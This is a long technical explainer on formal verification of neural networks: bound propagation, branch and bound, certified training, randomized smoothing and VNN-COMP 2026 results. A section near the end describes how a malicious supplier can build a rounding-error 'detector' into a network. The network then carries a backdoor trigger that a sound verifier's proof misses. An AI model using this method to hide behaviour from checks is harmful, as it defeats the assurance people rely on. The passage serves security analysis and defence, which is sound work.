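The example used a slope of ½ because that slope gives the tightest bound. For a general slope $\alpha$, the bound is the maximum of $(0.5 - \alpha)x + 0.5 - 0.5\alpha$ over $x$ from −1 to 1.

| Slope α | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

The original CROWN method set the slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, improves them by gradient steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any point and the result is still sound.

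No choice of $\alpha$ gives a bound below 0.25. A linear-programming solver that used the same upper line and required both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5) \ge x+0.5$ would also have an optimum of 0.25, at $x = -0.5$. The error comes from relaxing each unit separately, and removing it requires either a split or a constraint that links the units.

### Splitting

Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one. In the example, the verifier can split the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ into its two pieces, which means splitting the inputs at $x = 0$:

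- If $x \ge 0$, both units are active, so $f(x) = x - (x + 0.5) = -0.5$.
- If $x \le 0$, the unit outputs 0, so $f(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$, which is at most 0.

The larger of the two bounds is 0, which is the true maximum of $f$ and proves the property. Intervals alone would have required another split, because they give a bound of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for $x$ between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN typically combines these steps:

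1. Look for a counterexample. The tool starts from a large batch of inputs and moves each one in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, while keeping it inside the allowed region.
2. If this fails, compute one bound for the whole region. If the bound is good enough, the property holds.
3. Otherwise, split the region and put the parts on a list. Take a large batch from the list, bound all its members at once, discard those for which the property holds, and split the rest. Keep looking for counterexamples in the smaller parts.
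4. Stop when the list is empty (proved), when a counterexample turns up (violated), or when the time runs out (unknown).

The search needs many starting points because it can get stuck. Suppose the property were that $f$ never exceeds −0.1, which is violated because $f$ exceeds −0.1 for every $x$ below −0.4. A search that starts at $x = 0.5$ gets stuck because $f$ is flat there, which leaves no direction to follow. One that starts at $x = -0.2$ moves left and soon reaches a violation.

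Li and colleagues split ranges of inputs, which suits controllers with only a few inputs. For an image with 3,072 values, halving every range just once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes, so verifiers usually split unstable units instead. Each split creates two cases, and the unit is linear in both. When no unstable units remain, the verifier has nothing left to approximate. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, so the method depends on settling most of them early.

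This makes the choice of unit important. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that a verifier's scalability depends on it. One widely used rule, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Beta-CROWN*, estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the best. A refinement computes the bounds after each of the few most promising splits before choosing one.

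### What the β does

With a single input, a verifier can handle a split by narrowing the range of $x$. Deeper in a network, the condition that a unit is active cuts the input region along a bent surface, so the remaining region is not a box. Older branch-and-bound tools passed such conditions to a linear-programming solver, while bound propagation had to ignore them.

Wang and colleagues found a way to include them. Suppose the verifier had split the other unit in the example, and consider the case $x + 0.5 \ge 0$. That unit now outputs exactly $x + 0.5$, so

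$$f(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} - (x + 0.5) = -\frac{x}{2}.$$

Over the original range, this bound reaches 0.5 at $x = -1$, which is outside the current case. Since $x + 0.5$ is never negative in this case, adding $\beta(x+0.5)$ with any $\beta \ge 0$ still gives a valid upper bound. With $\beta = \tfrac12$, the sum is 0.25 for every $x$. The verifier can then recompute the limits of the first unit, whose input now lies between −0.5 and 1, to get the tighter line $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+0.5)/1.5$. With this line and $\beta = \tfrac13$, the bound falls to 0. In the remaining case, $x < -0.5$, both units are inactive and $f$ is 0.

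The multipliers $\beta$ are also needed for completeness. If a verifier splits both units, one of the four cases requires $x \ge 0$ and $x + 0.5 < 0$, which is impossible. If the verifier ignores these conditions, it computes a maximum of 1 for $f(x) = x$ and has no units left to split. Subtracting $x + 0.5$, which is negative in this case, gives the bound $x - (x + 0.5) = -0.5$, which rules the case out.

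Like the slopes, the multipliers give a valid bound whatever their values, so the tool improves both with the same gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that this method solves a problem equivalent to the linear program with its split conditions. It can give better bounds than the usual linear program because it can adjust the limits of the hidden units at the same time, which the linear program keeps fixed.

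The tool is named after these two parts, but it has since gained others. The current version adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that can link several units, according to the team's own description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the example, the constraint $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$ would prove $f(x) \le 0$ without any split. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) is also about relaxing units together. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses one binary variable per ReLU, as Lomuscio and Maganti did, and gets tight limits for each unit from α-CROWN. Clip-and-Verify, a step added in 2025, discards the parts of a region that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the limits of the hidden units, according to *The 6th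 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

### Why graphics processors help

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Bound propagation suits a GPU because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which are the same for every region on the list except for the limits. Li and colleagues report that a single GPU can process tens of thousands of regions simultaneously. The simplex method is less suited to a GPU because each step depends on the one before.

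On a common set of benchmarks for small colour photographs, Wang and colleagues' verifier was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver. The comparison changes both the algorithm and the hardware, so it does not show how much each contributed. The two changes are linked, though, because the multipliers $\beta$ allowed the developers to drop the solver, which ran poorly on a GPU.

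The strategy gives a looser bound in each region but bounds far more regions. Splitting then makes up for much of the looseness, because a curve or a kink is closer to a straight line over a shorter range.

### Other shapes around the outputs

In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues divide verification methods into two groups. Complete methods use SMT solvers or mixed-integer programs and do not scale well. Incomplete methods use linear programs, semidefinite programs or abstract interpretation, and may raise false alarms. The division is useful for describing a single calculation, but it no longer separates the leading tools, which achieve completeness by using an incomplete method inside branch and bound.

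**Abstract interpretation** runs a program on sets of values instead of single values, and replaces each set with a simpler shape that contains it. Astrée, the aircraft industry's checker, uses this method. For a neural network, the simplest shape is a box, which gives interval arithmetic again. Many tools use zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1.

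In the example, let $x = e_1$, with $e_1$ between −1 and 1. A zonotope must enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines, and each unstable unit adds a new variable for the gap between them:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \to 0.25 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2$$
$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.5) \to 0.5625 + 0.75e_1 + 0.1875e_3$$

The difference is $-0.3125 - 0.25e_1 + 0.25e_2 - 0.1875e_3$, which is at most 0.375. This bound matches the one from the linear relaxation with $\alpha = 0.75$, because the parallel lines fix the slope. It is tighter than the interval bound because both expressions contain $e_1$, so most of that term cancels.

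PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses several kinds of zonotope. It splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, propagates batches of zonotopes through a network on a GPU, and repeatedly narrows the inputs to a set that still encloses all the unsafe ones. Abstract interpretation and bound propagation have become hard to tell apart. DeepPoly, for example, was developed from abstract interpretation but bounds each ReLU with the same kind of lines as CROWN. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives DeepPoly as an example of the bounding step in branch and bound.

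Some tools compute the set of outputs exactly. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) starts with a polytope of inputs (a shape with flat sides) and cuts it wherever a ReLU switches pieces. In the example, this gives three input ranges, from −1 to −0.5, from −0.5 to 0, and from 0 to 1. Together, their outputs are exactly the numbers from −0.5 to 0. The method can also return every input that breaks a property, not just one. But it has to handle all three ranges separately, whereas the bounds needed only two cases. The number of ranges can also grow exponentially with the number of units. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, represents the pieces as star sets, which take less computation to transform. It computes approximate sets first, and exact ones only if the approximate ones fail.

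**Semidefinite relaxations** describe a ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$ by the conditions $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y - z) = 0$. The last condition contains products of variables, so the method replaces each product with a new variable. It then requires the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of actual products is. Because the matrix includes products of different units, it can capture relationships between units that separate linear bounds on each unit miss. The matrix has a row for every unit, so a network with 10,000 units needs about 50 million distinct entries.

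Wang and colleagues say these relaxations are typically the tightest of the incomplete methods but take a lot of computation. Their own method, stopped before it had finished all its cases, proved more images robust than one of these relaxations did, in about a thousandth of the time. A looser relaxation can therefore prove more in practice if it leaves time to split the problem into cases.

### From Reluplex to Marabou and NeuralSAT

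Marabou is the direct successor to Reluplex. According to Yang and colleagues, it accepts any activation function made of linear pieces and can run in parallel. ReluVal, another early tool, instead bounded the outputs with intervals, estimated how much each input influenced them, and split the influential inputs.

Marabou is not among the 13 tools in Ladner and colleagues' list for 2026. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, is the tool on that list that most clearly continues the solver tradition. It treats "this ReLU is active" as a true-or-false variable and uses the search methods of logic solvers, including clause learning. For example, if the solver finds that a violation is impossible whenever unit 3 is active and unit 8 is inactive, it records this and skips every later case with that combination. Plain branch and bound may have to rediscover the same fact in many branches.

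NeuralSAT uses an abstraction of the network to decide whether a case can contain a violation, whereas Reluplex repaired one variable at a time. NeuralSAT's developers say that, unlike many other verifiers, it needs no tuning for individual problems.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. For every $x$, the function in the example is equal to

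$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 0.5)\big) - 0.5.$$

Interval arithmetic on $g$ gives 0 to 1.5 for the inner unit, −1 to 0.5 for the value that enters the outer unit, 0 to 0.5 for the outer unit's output, and −0.5 to 0 for $g$ itself. This last range is exact, and finding it takes no lines or splits. Certified training aims to find weights like these.

An ordinary training procedure lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on each example. To make the network robust, one would like to lower the loss at the worst permitted change to each example, but computing that is as hard as verification. There are two substitutes. Adversarial training uses the worst change that an attack can find, and this gives a value that may be too low. Certified training uses bounds on the network's outputs, which give a value that may be too high:

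$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst case}} \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}$$

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier findings that interval arithmetic consistently beats tighter linear relaxations in training, even though it gives the loosest bounds. One explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss jump, which makes it harder to minimise. Another is that training with intervals produces weights for which interval bounds are nearly exact, as they are for $g$.

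Recent methods minimise a mix of the two substitutes, $(1-w)L_{\text{attack}} + wL_{\text{bound}}$ or something close to it. Melis and colleagues add a teacher network that they have already made robust by adversarial training. The student network learns to give the same answer for an attacked image as the teacher gives for the original, while the interval loss keeps the student verifiable. They then checked the students with α,β-CROWN. In the table, "certified" is the share of test images that the student classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

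| Images | Largest change per value | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
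| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Making a network verifiable lowers its accuracy on digits by less than one percentage point. On photographs, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, accuracy falls by almost 20 points, and the resulting network misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered images. The teacher networks had probably already lost some accuracy by training against attacks, so the full loss compared with an ordinary network is likely to be larger.

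In return, the students can be verified. Melis and colleagues put the certified accuracy of every teacher at about zero, although some teachers resist attacks better than their students do. The evidence for this figure is thin, because they tried only ten images per teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and ten failures out of ten are compatible with a success rate of up to about 25%. For the students, the gap between the last two columns is small, so the verifier can prove robustness for nearly all the images on which the attack fails.

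Progress has been greater for small changes than for large ones. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, plain interval training certifies 56% of the images and the new method 65%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 35.3% and 35.8%. (A network with a special architecture instead of ReLUs reaches 40.4%.) In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) noted that earlier papers usually reported only one point on each method's trade-off curve between ordinary and certified accuracy. When they tuned four methods along the whole curve, they also found that performance at the larger changes had stalled, and that plain interval training from 2019 was still among the best for high ordinary accuracy.

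Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing the training settings that score best on the test images and then reporting the scores on those same images. They followed this practice in their main experiments so that the results would be comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were always worse. Differences of half a point between methods therefore mean little.

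Even these networks take a long time to check. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying one method's CIFAR-10 networks took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the trade-off curves unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing does without bounds on the weights altogether. It builds a new classifier from an existing network. To classify an image, it adds random noise to every value, runs the network, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the network returns the winning class with probability $p > \tfrac12$, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image of Euclidean length less than

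$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The formula follows from how much the noise around two nearby images overlaps. In the worst case, the network assigns the winning class to everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the change moves the image straight towards that boundary. A change of length $r$ then lowers the probability of the class from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. For any other network with the same $p$, a change of this length leaves the probability at least as high.

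The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the method estimates it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same class, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, the certified radius is then about 0.62. If 10,000 copies all receive the same class, the radius rises only to 0.80. For an image with 3,072 values, both radii cover a change of 2/255 to every value, which has length 0.43, but not a change of 8/255, which has length 1.74.

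*Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, contrasts smoothing with interval and linear bounds. Smoothing gives one radius for all directions, while the bounds track the effect of each permitted change through the network and can allow larger changes in some directions than in others.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times for each decision, and the noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat. It concerns small changes to a given input, so it cannot cover a property such as "never advise clear of conflict when an intruder is straight ahead". Each certificate also has a small chance of being false, here up to 0.1%, because the sample of noise may have been unrepresentative, so the method is unsound by the definition used for verifiers.

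That chance of error is easier to accept than the one in an ordinary test, though, because it does not depend on where the images come from. Only the noise has to be random, and the person running the check draws it. The certificate applies to any image within the radius, even one chosen by an attacker. The method only needs to run the network, so it also works for networks of any size and architecture.

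NNV now offers another probabilistic check, based on conformal prediction, for networks and input regions too large for its star sets. It runs the network on a random sample of inputs and computes a range that should contain the output for a further random input with a stated probability. This guarantee requires the inputs themselves to be random, so it does not cover an input that an attacker has chosen.

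## How large a network can be verified, and can the answer be trusted?

The best evidence on size comes from VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. Developers submit their verifiers, and the organisers run them on rented machines of equal cost. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks (sets of related queries), and α,β-CROWN finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN won again.

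The competition is not independent of its entrants, because several organisers develop tools entered in it, each team chooses its own tool's settings, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. But the queries, scoring scripts and results are all public.

### What the best tool settled in 2026

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the queries come from one benchmark of text classifiers with only 128 ReLUs each, and the tool settled all of those. On the rest it settled 91%.

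Nearly half the queries need no case splits. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which settled 1,551 queries. It tries an attack, computes linear bounds for the whole region, and stops if neither is enough.

The ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, allow a direct comparison between current tools and those of 2017. Reluplex spent about 244 hours on the queries it settled and left five unanswered. The competition uses the same ten properties, but now checks the first four on all 45 networks and allows 116 seconds per query. Three tools settled all 186 queries. PyRAT took between one and three seconds on each of the first 45 queries in the results, all of which ended in proofs. Faster hardware accounts for part of the speedup.

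The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on a selection of benchmarks, in order of network size.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
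| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
| "Two-level lattice" networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16, large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

### Why the number of parameters misleads

If parameters determined the difficulty, VGG16 would be the hardest row and the drone controller the easiest. In fact α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 VGG16 properties in under half a minute each, and only the other three took about 18 minutes. (A vision transformer is an image classifier that uses the attention layers of a language model.)

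About three quarters of VGG16's parameters, some 103 million weights, belong to a single layer with 4,096 ReLUs, so they add only 4,096 units that might need a split. The whole network has about 13.6 million ReLUs, against 300 in ACAS Xu, but most of them may stay active or stay inactive for every allowed input. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, so the change can reach 9 positions in each of 64 filters, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units, while the others keep a fixed value. The change spreads from those 576 units in later layers.

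The lattice networks, by contrast, are large because their designer stacked several parallel computations into ordinary layers, which filled the weight matrices with zeros. They have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces.

For the indoor objects, each query covers a tiny region. It tests whether the classification stays the same when the camera moves, and the benchmark's proposers give as examples a shift of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A proof rate of 93% on networks with millions of parameters is less impressive when the movements are this small.

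The drone benchmark, by contrast, has only 275 parameters, but its stability condition must hold throughout a ring-shaped region of states, not just near one point. α,β-CROWN and a new tool, Vibecheck, proved all 68 properties that hold. PyRAT and NNV found most of the violations but proved none of these 68, although PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16.

The number of undecided units has the most direct effect. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen demonstrate this with Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. A simple rewrite of this kind shows why that hurts. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always active, so it outputs $z$ and a verifier needs no approximation. Now replace it by

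$$2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z),$$

which also equals $z$. Both new units switch at $z = 2$, in the middle of the range. With linear bounds (the upper line for the first unit, and a lower line of slope ½ for the second), the best the verifier can show is that the output is at most $z + 0.5$. It has to split to recover what was obvious before. The competition used 120 queries from this source, a mix of original and rewritten networks. The two leading tools settled all of them, while PyRAT settled 78% and NNV 48%.

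The comparison between VGG16 and the vision transformers also depends on how the queries were chosen. The α,β-CROWN team removed every transformer query that a basic attack or a single round of bound computation could settle, so the score of 123 out of 200 covers only the harder queries that remained. The queries for the team's 100-class photograph networks went through a similar filter, though about 18% of those kept had known counterexamples. Nobody reports such a filter for VGG16.

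Of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN left unresolved, 190 come from five image-classifier benchmarks in which every pixel may change slightly. For such queries, the largest networks that could be verified in 2026 had a few million parameters, and this limit depended heavily on how the networks had been trained.

### Certified accuracy

Kaulen supplied six such classifiers, trained with recent methods to be verifiable, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. "Certified" again means correctly classified and proved robust.

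| Images | Largest change per value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
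| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Kaulen calls these networks state-of-the-art. The 66.0% at 2/255 is slightly above the 65.1% that Melis and colleagues reached, and it comes with better ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, the network with a special architecture is still ahead at 40.4%.

The last column affects how to read the others, because if every unsettled image were robust, the standard network at 2/255 would reach 72.6% and the wide one 74.6%. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, and its certified accuracy may be lower only because it is harder to verify. At 8/255 almost every query has an answer, so it is clear that the networks are not robust on most images.

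Kaulen drew 60 queries from these networks for the competition and deliberately included 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck settled 33. No other tool settled more than 20.

### Wrong answers

The rules give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools lost points for incorrect answers. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and α,β-CROWN one. These totals do not separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous.

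One error in more than 3,000 answers is an excellent record, but there may be other errors that went undetected. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a proof, so they discover a false one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property.

SobolBox samples a network at many points, searches for the extreme outputs and reports a proof if these satisfy the property. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and caught two errors in all.

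ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, in about one second each, and received the top score on that benchmark. α,β-CROWN took up to 100 seconds per query and failed to prove 77 of them. But on the benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's transformer results may be genuine. However, the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every query with a findable counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. The 77 extra proofs need to be confirmed before they are counted.

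Two benchmarks test for such errors directly. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN made its only error on this benchmark. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles into networks, much like the construction in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half the puzzles have a solution and half do not, and the correct answers are known in advance. CORA's only error and all 14 of SuperSimple's occurred on SAT ReLU. The organisers do not yet score tools against these known answers, but they plan to explore doing so.

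ACT also checks for bugs of this kind by running the network on sample inputs and testing whether every value falls within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds exposes an error, but passing the test on these inputs does not prove that the bounds hold for others.

How far to trust a verifier's author is also becoming a practical question. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's language models. It came second, settled 3,108 queries and had no incorrect answers in the main track. That record is evidence that the code works, but it rests on the same cross-checks, which cannot confirm a proof.

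### Rounding and the deployed program

Even a counterexample can be hard to judge. A property is an exact statement, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every step. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the property being checked, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the loosened version, and both could count as correct.

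Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count as evidence that another tool's proof is false. The organisers also fixed the version of the software that computes the outputs, because a different version might give a different verdict on a borderline case. This makes the scores reproducible, but the verdict on a borderline case can still be wrong.

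The reason is that the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ are two apart, so a computer that adds 1 to $2^{24}$ gets $2^{24}$ again. Hence

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

The exact answer is 1, and 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 in either order. A graphics processor usually splits a long sum into groups, which can change with the hardware or software library. A proof over real numbers does not account for the rounding in any of these computations.

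*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) turns this into an attack. Its networks contain a "detector", a linear unit whose output depends on the precision or the order of the computation. A simple version has the weights $2^{24}$, $1$ and $-2^{24}$, and receives the constant input 1 three times. Call its output $d$. In exact arithmetic $d = 1$, while in a 32-bit program that adds from left to right $d = 0$. Now let $t$, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly an image contains some secret pattern, and add the unit

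$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t - d).$$

For a verifier that works with $d = 1$, this unit always outputs 0 and can be ignored. In the deployed program it outputs $t$, which later layers can use to force any decision the attacker wants. The deployed network therefore has a back door, even though the verifier's proof is correct for the network as a mathematical function.

The method for building such a part into any existing network comes from Zombori and colleagues, who in 2021 constructed networks on which a verifier gave false assurances. The newer attack targets verifiers that are sound in the usual sense, meaning that their bounds enclose the exact output. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that this is the wrong output to enclose, because deployed networks do not compute it exactly.

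Rounding errors affect both the verifier and the network, and they differ between the programs used to run a network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker who can alter the architecture or the weights can use these errors to make CROWN, the predecessor of α,β-CROWN, return a wrong result. The paper concludes that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no safety guarantee against malicious networks, or against malicious inputs to a network that has not been tampered with.

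Rounding error is a much greater risk when a network comes from an untrusted source. A network built in good faith can fail this way only if its highest score leads the next by no more than the accumulated rounding error, which is typically tiny. But a malicious supplier can choose weights like $2^{24}$ to make the error as large as the signal, then deliver the network with a proof of its safety.

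### Making room for rounding

One reply is to include the rounding in the bounds. When a program adds $n$ products $w_i x_i$ in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the error is at most about

$$n\,u \sum_i |w_i x_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24}.$$

A verifier can widen the range of every unit by this amount. For the detector above, the allowance is $3 \times 2^{-24} \times (2^{25} + 1)$, or about 6. The range for $d$ then includes both 0 and 1, so the verifier no longer misses the back door. For an ordinary unit with 1,000 inputs, where the absolute values of the products of weights and inputs add up to 10, the allowance is only about 0.0006.

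Allowing for rounding error loosens the bounds, so the verifier needs more splits. The allowances grow from layer to layer as later weights multiply them, and they assume the worst case, although real rounding errors partly cancel. If the same honest unit used 16-bit arithmetic, with $u = 2^{-11}$, the allowance would rise to about 5, and the verifier could prove very little.

Among the competing tools, PyRAT makes the clearest claim of this kind. Its developers say it accounts for floating-point error when it runs on an ordinary processor (CPU). They entered it on a machine without a graphics processor (GPU) in 2025, and on one with both a CPU and a GPU in 2026. In 2026 it settled 2,679 queries, about 500 fewer than α,β-CROWN, on networks up to the size of VGG16. The results do not separate CPU runs from GPU runs, so they do not show how the guarantee affects performance. If PyRAT's bounds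 enclose only the exact output, the objection about deployed networks still applies.

Jia and Rinard want the verifier and the deployed program to use matching arithmetic. They also suggest quantized networks, which replace floating-point numbers with a small set of values. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order unless they overflow, so a detector would find no rounding differences.

The competition includes three traffic-sign classifiers that take this to an extreme by restricting most or all of their parameters to −1 and 1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them. At most nine were left to prove, so the result is limited evidence about the effect of quantization. The network with only binary parameters classified 82% of German signs correctly, compared with 95–96% for the two that keep some real-valued parameters. It also used smaller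 images, which may explain part of the gap.

### Proofs that another program can check

Another approach is to keep the verifier as it is and have it record the steps behind its answer. For the earlier example, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$, the record would contain the split at $x = 0$ and the inequalities that bound $f$ on each side.

A checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every $x$ and that the inequalities combine as claimed. It does not need to reconstruct how the verifier chose the split or found the bounds. In a larger network, the record for each case is a list of multipliers, one for each inequality, which combine the inequalities into an impossible statement such as $0 \ge 1$. The checker can do this arithmetic with exact fractions, so rounding errors inside the verifier no longer matter. The checker can also be short enough to be verified itself, as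 the far larger CompCert compiler was. With such a checker, a proof from Vibecheck or ACT would be as trustworthy as one from any other tool.

The main drawback is the length of the record, which grows with the number of cases. One of the competition's benchmarks uses networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs. With three inequalities per ReLU, each case could need 5,250 multipliers, and a search with a million cases would produce about 5 billion numbers, or 21 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Many multipliers would be zero, so a real record could be much shorter. Computing with exact fractions is also slow, which was one of the problems the general-purpose solvers had with ACAS Xu in 2017.

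Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on proof production, from 2022, 2025 and 2026. Guy Katz, the lead author of the Reluplex paper, co-wrote the first two, and NeuralSAT's developers wrote the third. The competition's organisers do not yet ask for proofs, but they call requiring them a longer-term goal.

A checked record would have caught a false proof about the vision transformers but not the back door, because the inequalities describe the network over the real numbers, where $d$ is exactly 1. To cover the deployed program, each equation in the record would need an allowance for rounding error, and the checker would need to be given the precision the network will run in.

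## What should be proved, and about which environment?

An independent checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to choose the property to prove. This is manageable for a network that gives collision-avoidance advice, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. But nobody knows how to write down the property for a network that detects pedestrians in camera images.

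### Why a pedestrian has no formula

The specification would have to be "for every image that shows a pedestrian, the network reports a pedestrian". The second half is easy to formalise, but the first half needs a test on the pixel values that is true for every image with a pedestrian in it, including a wheelchair user, a child half hidden by a van and someone in a dark coat at night. It must also be false for an image of a poster that shows a man walking. Such a test would itself detect pedestrians, so the car could use it instead of the network.

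Developers use labelled images instead, which give the right answer for a finite number of cases. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that manual annotation can introduce errors into these answers. Wing suggests making the data an explicit part of the problem. Instead of $M \models P$, the verifier would prove $D, M \models P$, where $D$ describes the data the model has to work on, including data that nobody has seen yet. She then asks how anyone can trust $D$, since it may rest on the same assumptions that went into the model. For example, developers who forgot wheelchair users when collecting training images will probably forget them again when writing $D$.

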